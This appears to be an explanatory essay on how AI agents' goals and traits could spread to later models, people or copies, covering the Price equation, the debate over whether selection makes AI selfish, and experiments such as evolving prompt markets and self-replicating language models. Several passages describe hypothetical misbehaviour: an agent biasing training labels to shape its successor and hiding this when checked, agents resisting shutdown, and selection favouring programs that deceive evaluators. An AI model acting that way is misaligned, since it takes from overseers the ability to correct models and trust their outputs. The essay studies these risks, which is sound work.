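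All these traits are much simpler than a plan to keep a collection readable for 200 years. The archive agent could describe that plan in ordinary text, but the developer could then read and remove it. Feng and colleagues discuss an intermediate case called phantom transfer, in which a teacher answers everyday questions and a filter removes any answer that seems to reveal the teacher's preference. The preference can still reach unrelated models, perhaps because the remaining answers contain faint traces of it that a careful reader can often find. Whichever method the agent used, a developer would have to choose its output as training data, perhaps without knowing what was in it.

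### Personas that users pass around

In 2025, some chatbot users began posting conversations with characters that seemed to have emerged in their chats. These conversations often included mystical talk of spirals and awakening. Users also shared prompts that others could paste into a chatbot to bring out a similar character. This looks like a chatbot persona spreading through people, and it could also spread through data if future models train on the posts.

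This evidence is much weaker than the experiments with numbers. There is no comparison group, and people whose chatbot ignored the prompt have little reason to post about it. Similar personas can also appear without any contact between users. Many agents in Anthropic's programming project came up with the same name, and many users talking to one model about consciousness might well encounter much the same character. Users also edit the prompts and decide which replies to share, so it is hard to tell how much the chatbot contributes to the spread.

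To test whether posted prompts pass on a specific character, researchers could start some new conversations with a posted prompt, some with a prompt of the same length on another subject, and some with no prompt. If readers who didn't know which conversations had received which prompt could match the resulting characters to the original posts, the prompts would have passed on something specific. Even then, the user who pasted the prompt would have done the copying.

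### Helping to build the next model

AI developers increasingly use existing models to make new ones. Feng and colleagues note that language models write training data, filter text, label which of two answers is better and judge other models' output. Each of these tasks can influence the next model.

Suppose the archive agent labels answers used to train the next model. When two answers are equally good and one recommends preserving old records, it picks that one 55% of the time. In 100 such pairs, an auditor would expect about 55 choices for preservation, a result that an unbiased labeller could easily produce by chance. In 10,000 pairs there would be about 5,500, which is ten standard deviations above an even split. An auditor who suspected the bias could easily find it by checking enough pairs, but a small routine check would probably miss it, and the next model would meanwhile learn from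 all the labels.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Engineers were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this overstates the gain in productivity. An automated Claude reviewer also reads proposed changes.

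In one research project, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could achieve, compared with 23% for two human researchers who spent about a week on it. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. Anthropic says Claude is still much worse than people at choosing which goals to pursue.

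These figures are evidence that Claude has an opportunity to influence future models, but not that it has tried to pass on any of its preferences. Its 80% share of the code also doesn't measure its influence, because most code has nothing to do with what a future model will value. For example, Claude's work in April 2026 included more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, but one line in the program that scores a new model's answers could matter more than all of them.

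Researchers could test for intent by giving a model the same labelling job twice, once for a system that will replace it and once for an unrelated system that nobody will use. A model that favours preservation out of habit should do so both times. If a model did so only for its replacement, and stopped when it thought someone was checking, that would be much better evidence that it was trying to influence its replacement.

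Influence doesn't require intent, since the teacher model that preferred owls passed on that preference while only continuing lists of numbers. But influence that nobody maintains is likely to fade. If a new model appeared every year and kept nine-tenths of a trait from the one before, about 12% of the trait would be left after 20 years and practically none after 200. For the archive agent's goal to last, some successor would have to hold it strongly enough to detect and correct the loss, and the developer would have to allow the correction.

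### Are these just memes?

A follower of Dawkins might object that these are all forms of replication. Archivists copy a habit from one another, and a student model copies a preference from its teacher. Animals die but their genes survive, so an agent whose goal survives in people or other models seems to have reproduced in the way that matters.

Much of this is right. Few things last 200 years unless somebody copies them, so lasting influence nearly always requires self-propagation if copied information counts. Exceptions include the collection etched in a durable material. Selection can also act on what people copy, as it did when Weick and Gilfillan's groups dropped the complicated procedures. Richerson et al. (2003) write that culture shares many properties with genetic inheritance but also differs from it in many ways. A running successor that shares the archive agent's design and goal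 counts as self-propagation even in the narrow sense.

But a habit can't do everything that a running copy of the agent can. Suppose manufacturers stop making disks in year 150. A copy of the archive agent would look for another way to keep the records readable. Archivists who had inherited only the habit might go on recopying disks until the last drive broke. They could find a better method, but they have purposes of their own and would look for one only if they also cared about keeping the records readable.

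A running copy needs hardware and electricity from the start, whereas archivists who keep up a custom already support themselves. A custom is therefore a cheap way for an agent to have influence, but it doesn't bring the agent any resources, because archives can follow its advice without paying it.

It is also less clear how accurately people copy one another. Baum and colleagues describe one school of psychologists who think innate mental tendencies largely determine people's beliefs and habits. Boyd and Richerson think people can transmit culture accurately, at least in the short term. The dark-room experiments give some support to both views, since the exaggeration persisted after the people who introduced it had left, but drifted towards the estimate people would have made without it.

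Because of that drift, counting memes is a misleading way to measure an agent's influence. Its influence is the difference between what people do and what they would have done without the agent. If every archivist in 200 years recopies the oldest files because any sensible archivist would, the agent has had no influence on the habit, however common it is.

The work needed to end the agent's influence also depends on how that influence is carried. Removing the agent's copies would mean stopping every running instance and deleting every stored copy of the weights. Ending a custom would mean persuading the archivists to drop it, and removing a trait from later models would mean detecting it and then retraining them.

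## When selection favours agents that spread

People may like having an agent's copies and so never try to remove them. In the example of the ten libraries, the tenth agent's line could therefore outnumber all the others even if the agent had no interest in copying itself.

### Counting who comes next

In the early 1970s, George Price found an equation for how the average of any trait changes in a population. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives it in a few lines, and a small example makes the derivation easier to follow.

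Suppose there are 100 archive agents. Ninety never copy themselves, so there are still 90 of them next year. The other ten copy themselves, and each leaves 1.5 agents on average, which makes 15. The copiers' share rises from 10% to 14.3% (15 of 105).

Let x be a type's share of the population, f its fitness (the number of agents it will have next year for each one it has now) and z its value for the trait of interest. Here z is 1 for copiers and 0 for everyone else, so the population average of z is the copiers' share.

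1. Next year, the agents that come from a given type make up a share of x × f / (average f).
2. If z′ is the average trait of the agents that a type leaves, next year's average trait is the sum of x × f × z′ / (average f) over all types.
3. Subtracting this year's average, and writing z′ as z + (z′ − z), gives the Price equation:

change in average z = Cov(f, z) / (average f) + average of f × (z′ − z) / (average f)

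Cov(f, z), the covariance of fitness and the trait, is the average of f × z minus the product of the averages of f and z. It is positive when the types with more of the trait leave more agents. In the example, it is 0.15 − 1.05 × 0.1 = 0.045. Dividing by the average fitness of 1.05 gives 0.043, the rise of 4.3 percentage points.

The second term covers imperfect inheritance. Suppose a tenth of the agents that copiers leave are not copiers, perhaps because someone changed their instructions. Then z′ is 0.9 for copiers, the second term is −0.014, and their share rises only to 12.9%. If this continues, copiers level off at 70% of the population, because they keep producing agents that don't copy. If a third or more of the agents they left were non-copiers, copying would die out.

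The equation doesn't depend on what an agent wants, and the trait doesn't have to cause the spreading. If agents that copy themselves happened to write longer reports than other agents, reports would get longer on average, even if nobody liked long reports.

The trait can also be fitness itself. With perfect inheritance, the equation then becomes

change in average fitness = variance of fitness / average fitness

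A variance can't be negative, so average fitness never falls. This result, a version of the biologist R. A. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, can fail when inheritance is poor. Suppose one type leaves three offspring, only 30% of which work, and another leaves 1.5, 90% of which work. The first type shrinks by a tenth each generation and the second grows by 35%. Harris notes that experiments with viruses have confirmed this effect, which biologists call survival of the flattest.

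### Will competition make AI selfish?

In 2023, Hendrycks argued that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, because natural selection will act on them and it usually favours selfishness. He expects AI agents to meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, since they will differ from one another, later ones will resemble earlier ones, and some will spread more than others. The resemblance doesn't require copying, since a company can imitate a rival's agent. He expects competition to decide which agents spread, because companies and armies that refuse to hand decisions to AI will lose to those that do.

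Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has every option the first one has, plus some illegal ones, so it should make at least as much money. Other companies then adopt agents like it. Similarly, agents that people find awkward to switch off will tend to last longer.

Hendrycks also doubts that the reasons animals sometimes help one another would lead AI systems to protect people. Returning favours makes sense for AI systems only while people have something to offer, and AI systems aren't our relatives.

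The legal example is weaker if customers can tell the two agents apart, because many will refuse to sign contracts with the one that merely avoids getting caught, and its extra options will lose it business. Hendrycks also uses "selfish" very broadly, for behaviour that increases an agent's own propagation at others' expense, with or without intent. That definition includes a spreadsheet program that replaced bookkeepers. To show that agents will deceive people or seize power, he needs a reason to think that these particular traits will help agents spread.

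### Dogs, cats and control of breeding

Dogs also vary, inherit traits and leave different numbers of offspring. But many breeds are gentle and obedient, because breeders wanted them that way and often killed dogs that bit people. Boudry and Friederich use such cases to argue against Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine*. They think his definition of natural selection includes dog breeding, but his conclusions hold only when nobody chooses which individuals reproduce.

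They call evolution domesticated if people control which individuals reproduce, and feral if the individuals have regained control of their own reproduction. There are degrees in between. Most house cats choose their own mates, so biologists often regard them as only partly domesticated. Applied to AI, this test depends on who controls copying:

| How agents become more numerous | Who starts the copies? | Who decides which agents get copied? | Status |
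|---|---|---|---|
| A company runs more of its best-selling model | The company | The company and its customers | Domesticated |
| An AI designs several successors and people pay to run one | People | People, from designs the AI proposed | Domesticated |
| An agent starts helpers within a budget | The agent | The agent, within limits people set | Partly domesticated |
| An agent spreads across hijacked computers | The agent | Nobody | Feral |

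Hendrycks's market belongs mostly in the first row. He worries that competition will leave companies so little choice that their control hardly matters. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, and Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer over the decades, with the help of regulation.

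They admit that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor, because it has so many uses and engineers don't understand its inner workings well. But breeders didn't understand genetics either, and they still produced useful animals, along with some potatoes that were unexpectedly poisonous.

"Domesticated" AI can still be dangerous. An army that chooses its deadliest weapon system for further production is breeding AI the way some people breed fighting dogs. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AI systems competed for many generations without human supervision. They describe a scenario by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos in which millions of robots fight inside a walled jungle for control of a factory, and the winners use it to make more robots like themselves. Such robots would probably resist anyone who tried to switch them off.

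AI agents outside human control might also plan their own evolution. If an agent on hijacked computers chose its successors as carefully as a dog breeder does, selection would no longer be blind, and analogies with wild animals would be less useful.

The dispute moved to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned in *Evolvable AI* of a new "major transition" in evolution, biologists' term for a change as large as the one from single cells to multicellular animals. Boudry answered in *Domesticated, not feral* that evolvable AI was not yet a Darwinian threat. The three replied that the threat was too grave to leave to intuition. Lo and Zhao treat the dispute as part of a wider discussion of whether people will keep directing AI's evolution or whether it will become increasingly autonomous.

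Boudry's "not yet" is a reasonable description of 2026, since the known cases of language models spreading between computers all come from tests. That fact is much weaker evidence about 2036, and a warning about the future can be right even if almost every copy today runs because somebody paid for it.

### When AI proposes and people choose

In the second row of the table, an AI system proposes new designs and people decide which ones get computing power. Harris bases his model on this arrangement.

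He represents possible AI programs as points on a branching tree. Each program has some probability of proposing each of the programs on the branches below it, and people can't change these probabilities. They control only fitness, which is the amount of computing power they give to a program's descendants. A child may have little in common with its parent, and the process never returns to an earlier point on the tree. In animals, by contrast, most genetic mutations are small, and a later mutation can reverse an earlier one.

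What matters in the long run is how well a program's descendants do. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of only 1, but its descendants all have a fitness of 2. After ten generations, A's line is three times its original size and B's is 512 times its original size. Harris captures this with the lineage exponent:

lineage exponent = limit of (size of the line after s generations)^(1/s), as s grows

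The exponent is the line's average growth factor per generation over the long run, which is 1 for A and 2 for B. A descendant can't have a higher exponent than its ancestor, because its line is part of the ancestor's. If every program has an exponent, any branch whose exponent falls below the original program's eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population, however successful it looked at first.

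This process may not keep producing fitter programs. If each program proposes exactly one successor, and that successor is always slightly worse than itself, fitness falls forever because people never have a better program to choose. A capable AI might design a worse successor by mistake, or because it could only reach a better design by way of a temporarily worse one.

The result changes if every program has at least a fixed chance, say 1%, of producing a locked copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and only ever produces copies of itself. Harris proves that if there is an upper limit on the fitness the process can reach, average fitness then approaches that limit, and nearly the whole population ends up with fitness close to it.

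Locked copies have this effect because they preserve good designs. Suppose a program with a fitness of 2 appears once, and all its children except the locked copies are failures. The locked copies still double every generation. If they start as one millionth of the population and everything else grows by a factor of 1.8 per generation, they catch up after about 131 generations. An even better program can later overtake them in the same way.

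A weaker condition, that every program has a fixed chance of proposing some successor at least as fit as itself, guarantees much less. With a 10% chance and a maximum fitness of 2, Harris's result shows only that the long-run growth factor is at least 0.2, so the population could still collapse.

If fitness has no upper limit, even locked copies don't guarantee that most programs will be good. A new program can be so successful that its children outnumber all earlier programs, and most of those children may be useless.

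### Selection for deceiving the judges

Harris also considers what happens when people choose programs partly because of a false impression. In this version, a program's fitness is the sum of what it gains by being capable and what it gains by deceiving its evaluators, and the two evolve independently. With locked copies and a limit on fitness, selection drives both to their maximum.

For example, suppose capability can contribute up to 1.5 to fitness and deception up to 0.2. A program with the greatest possible capability has a fitness of 1.5 if it is honest and 1.7 if it is as deceptive as possible. If the two lines start at the same size and pass on their traits unchanged, the deceptive line is about 520 times as large after 50 generations, without anyone having to choose deception.

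Harris's model weakens Boudry and Friederich's reply to the objection that a selfish AI could pretend to be docile so that people would keep it. They answer that the objection assumes the AI is already selfish, and that nobody has given a good reason to expect deception to build up over many generations without designers noticing and selecting against it. In Harris's model, deception builds up because slightly more deceptive programs get slightly more computing power. The model doesn't explain why designers would fail to respond.

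If breeders did respond to deception, selection could favour honesty. Suppose deception adds 0.2 to a program's fitness when it works and subtracts 1 when someone catches it. Deception then raises fitness on average only if people catch it less than one time in six. Breeders who check carefully can therefore get honest programs, but if more deception went undetected, their checks would also look more effective than they were.

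Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, because no person judges them and a program therefore gains nothing by being charming. He acknowledges that programs might still find ways to score well without being useful.

His model leaves out AI systems that communicate, form coalitions or change their designs in response to what people do. It also doesn't allow code from two branches to be merged, although companies constantly borrow ideas from one another. Boudry and Friederich give this borrowing as one reason standard natural selection fits technology poorly. The main results describe what happens eventually, so we can't tell from them whether it would take ten generations or ten million.

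### A market for arithmetic

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested what selection does to real language-model agents. They put 20 agents in a market for 25 rounds. The agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions they received before each task. In each round, all the agents got the same arithmetic problem, which involved multiplying and subtracting five-digit numbers.

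Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and received 100 for every answer it submitted, right or wrong. In one version of the market, a wrong answer cost 500. In another, the agent paid one unit for every token it wrote and nothing for wrong answers. An agent that ran out of money left the market. The researchers' program then picked one of the five most profitable survivors, asked the model to write a variation of that agent's prompt, and gave the new prompt to a replacement.

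A third, neutral version had no money. Each round, the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with variations on randomly chosen survivors. This showed what rewriting prompts might do without selection. The researchers ran each version ten times.

| Market | Accuracy, first to last round | Average tokens, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
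| Tokens cost money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The payments explain the direction of these changes. When wrong answers cost money, an agent had to be right more than 80% of the time to make a profit. When tokens cost money, it had to write fewer than 100 a round. An agent that wrote 309 tokens a round lost 209 units each time and went bankrupt in the fifth round. Even at the final average of 160 tokens, an agent lost money, so selection was still removing agents when the experiment ended.

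The neutral result makes the rise to 94% harder to interpret. The increase from 38% to 67% was not statistically significant, but the model may tend to add helpful detail when it rewrites a prompt, which could explain some of the improvement in the first market. Selection did make a difference, because final accuracy was significantly higher in the first market than in the neutral one. Pilgrim and colleagues could not rule out that rewriting alone caused the increase in tokens in the first market.

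The collapse to 10% is the more worrying result. Agents that wrote less also did less working and so made more mistakes, even though the token market didn't directly reward wrong answers. Across all the agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. Selection for short answers therefore also favoured bad ones, just as selection for copying could make reports longer in the earlier example. By the end, prompts in this market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every remaining agent descended from the same founder.

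The agents couldn't have planned any of this, because they didn't know how the market worked, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds. They also couldn't copy themselves. The researchers' program did all the copying, and it copied only prompts. By Boudry and Friederich's test, this was domesticated evolution, but it still produced something no sensible breeder would want, much as potato breeding sometimes did.

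Real customers who checked the answers would soon stop paying for a calculator that was right one time in ten, so the result is more relevant to work they can't easily check, such as legal research or confirming that a million old files are still readable. The result comes from one model doing one kind of task, in a market where agents didn't trade or talk with each other.

### Models that train their offspring

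In Pilgrim's market, an outside program did the copying. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, gave more of that job to the models. He built tiny language models, none with more than about 1.2 million parameters, that reproduce as follows:

1. When prompted with "Let there be life!", the parent writes out a string of text, which serves as its genome.
2. The string is also a computer program. When run, it trains a new model to write out the same string.
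3. The new model sometimes makes mistakes when it writes the string, and these mistakes are its mutations.

A sandbox called "the box" runs the program and prompts the new model. It doesn't inspect genomes or correct mistakes. Hintze compares it to the physics and chemistry that a living cell depends on. The instructions and the variation therefore come from the models, while the experimenter provides the computers and decides how much computing each model gets.

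To see whether selection could improve such models, Hintze started with a deliberately poor one, whose offspring were exact copies only about 5.5% of the time. He kept up to 100 models in each generation and gave each the same computing budget. Models that used less of it for training had more left to produce offspring. After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies. Most of the increase came from two mutations, each of which only deleted a line break in the genome.

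In an earlier attempt, Hintze selected models for how fast they reproduced, regardless of whether their offspring worked. One mutant reproduced extremely fast because it hardly trained its offspring, and in generation 17 it was chosen as the parent 99 times out of 100. None of those offspring could reproduce, and the population went extinct one generation later.

The models could also pass on their weights directly. This takes much less computation than training, but a perfect copy has no mutations for selection to act on, so Hintze had the copying program change a few weights at random each time. At the highest mutation rate, most of 100 populations died out because too many changes broke the program. In 12 others, two stray characters switched off the line of the program that made the changes, so the models copied themselves perfectly and stopped evolving.

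These frozen populations resemble Harris's locked copies. They suggest that an agent that copies its own weights exactly might not evolve into something more selfish, because all its descendants would have the same weights. It could still spread, and different lines could still compete. Its descendants' notes and instructions could also change, and Pilgrim's experiment shows that changing the instructions alone can alter behaviour a great deal.

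Larger models had more trouble reproducing by training. Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B, which has about 600 million parameters, to train a new model of the same size on text that the parent had written. The child learned to copy the genome well, but after about two days on one high-end chip, it had recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. He estimates that making a population of 100 better copies would take about four and a half years on a single consumer graphics card.

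Five leading commercial models and two large open ones could write a working genome when Hintze asked, but none of the smaller models he tried, which were cheap enough to reproduce by training, could do so. The models that could design the process were too expensive to reproduce that way. This makes it less likely that capable chatbots will soon evolve by training their own offspring. But Hintze thinks people could already cheaply evolve small programs that do one harmful thing.

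### A race for space

Copying is harder to control when the copies are far apart. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson considers what would happen if many groups of colonists spread between the stars. Those that spread fastest reach new places first, so after enough journeys their descendants occupy the frontier. The first colonists may have had many different aims, but most won't be found at the frontier unless they help colonists arrive early.

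Suppose suitable stars are ten light-years apart and ships travel at half the speed of light, so each journey takes 20 years. One group spends ten years at each star building new ships. Another spends 100 years at each star because it also builds museums. The first group advances ten light-years every 30 years, and the second every 120 years. After 12,000 years, the first group could have reached stars 4,000 light-years away and the second only 1,000. A sphere with four times the radius has 64 times the volume, so the second group could hold at most a sixty-fourth of the space the first could reach.

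The museum builders can expand their frontier as fast as their rivals by building the museums later. They can spend the first ten years at each star building ships, as their rivals do, and start on the museums once the ships have left. In the Price equation, there is then no covariance between liking museums and spreading, so selection doesn't change how common museum builders are.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a general version of this idea in 2019, which he called the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is roughly that people could use any strategy for gaining influence over the future that an AI with unwanted goals and similar resources could use. If people start with 99% of the world's resources, they might then hope to keep about 99% of the influence. The name comes from game theory, where a player can sometimes guarantee at least a draw by borrowing the opponent's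 strategy.

The assumption is most plausible for goals that can wait. The archive agent can't spend 10,000 years expanding and then return to its disks, because the records would be unreadable by then. Some goals also rule out the winning strategy. If the fastest colonists strip every planet they reach, people who want to keep those planets intact can't do the same. Hendrycks's two companies have the same problem, since an agent that really cares about obeying the law can't copy its rival's crimes.

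Even patient colonists have to pass their goal on accurately. If 1% of settlements lost interest in museums at each new star, only about 2% of those at the four-hundredth star would still want to build any. The second term of the Price equation measures this kind of change. Such changes matter less for colonists who want only to spread, because a settlement that stops spreading doesn't pass the change on.

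### One holder against a multiplying population

The Price equation also applies to money. If x is a holder's share of all resources and f is the factor by which its holdings grow, the equation no longer depends on the number of agents. This is why the immortal animal that never bred could keep up with a line of breeders once its holdings grew as fast as their numbers.

A population may have an advantage because its members can try different things. Lo and Zhao give an example in which this variety is essential. Each individual chooses one of two actions, only one of which succeeds in any generation. Those who choose correctly leave m offspring, and the rest leave none. If everyone chooses the same action, the whole line dies out the first time that action fails. The line grows fastest in the long run if the fraction choosing each action equals the probability that the action succeeds.

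Suppose m is 2 and the first action succeeds 60% of the time. The best line has 60% of its members choose that action, so it grows by a factor of 1.2 when the action succeeds and shrinks to 0.8 of its size when the action fails. A gambler who follows the Kelly rule with the biased coin described earlier stakes a fifth of their money each time and gets the same factors. One owner can therefore match the population by dividing its money as the population divides its members.

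This works only if the resource can be divided and managed from one place. An agent on Earth can own shares in ten countries, but it can't run a settlement 1,000 light-years away, because a question and its answer would take 2,000 years to travel there and back. It would have to send a system that could make decisions on the spot. That system could be a different kind from the agent, but it would have to reproduce, or build other things that did, to keep up with Hanson's fastest colonists.

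Populations can also adapt when the world changes, as the types that suit the new conditions multiply. Lo and Zhao show that this can be very slow if those types are initially rare. In their models, adaptation is faster when individuals learn and pass on what they learn, and faster still when they generate several variants of their behaviour and keep the best, provided learning is effective enough. The individuals in these models reproduce, but a single owner can also test variants without reproducing. The archive agent could try 20 investment plans with £100 each, then put the rest of its money into the best one.

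The agent's success would depend on how it judged the plans. Lo and Zhao find that if the measure is wrong, trying more variants makes agents approach the wrong behaviour faster. Natural selection can eventually correct this, though perhaps slowly, because it acts on actual outcomes. If a single archive agent judged storage firms by how many files they held, without checking that the files still opened, it might put all its money into the worst firm. Among 1,000 independent archives, those that checked would keep readers who cared about the records, and might gradually replace the others. But if the readers never opened the files either, the careless archives would be cheaper to run and could spread as the silent calculators did.
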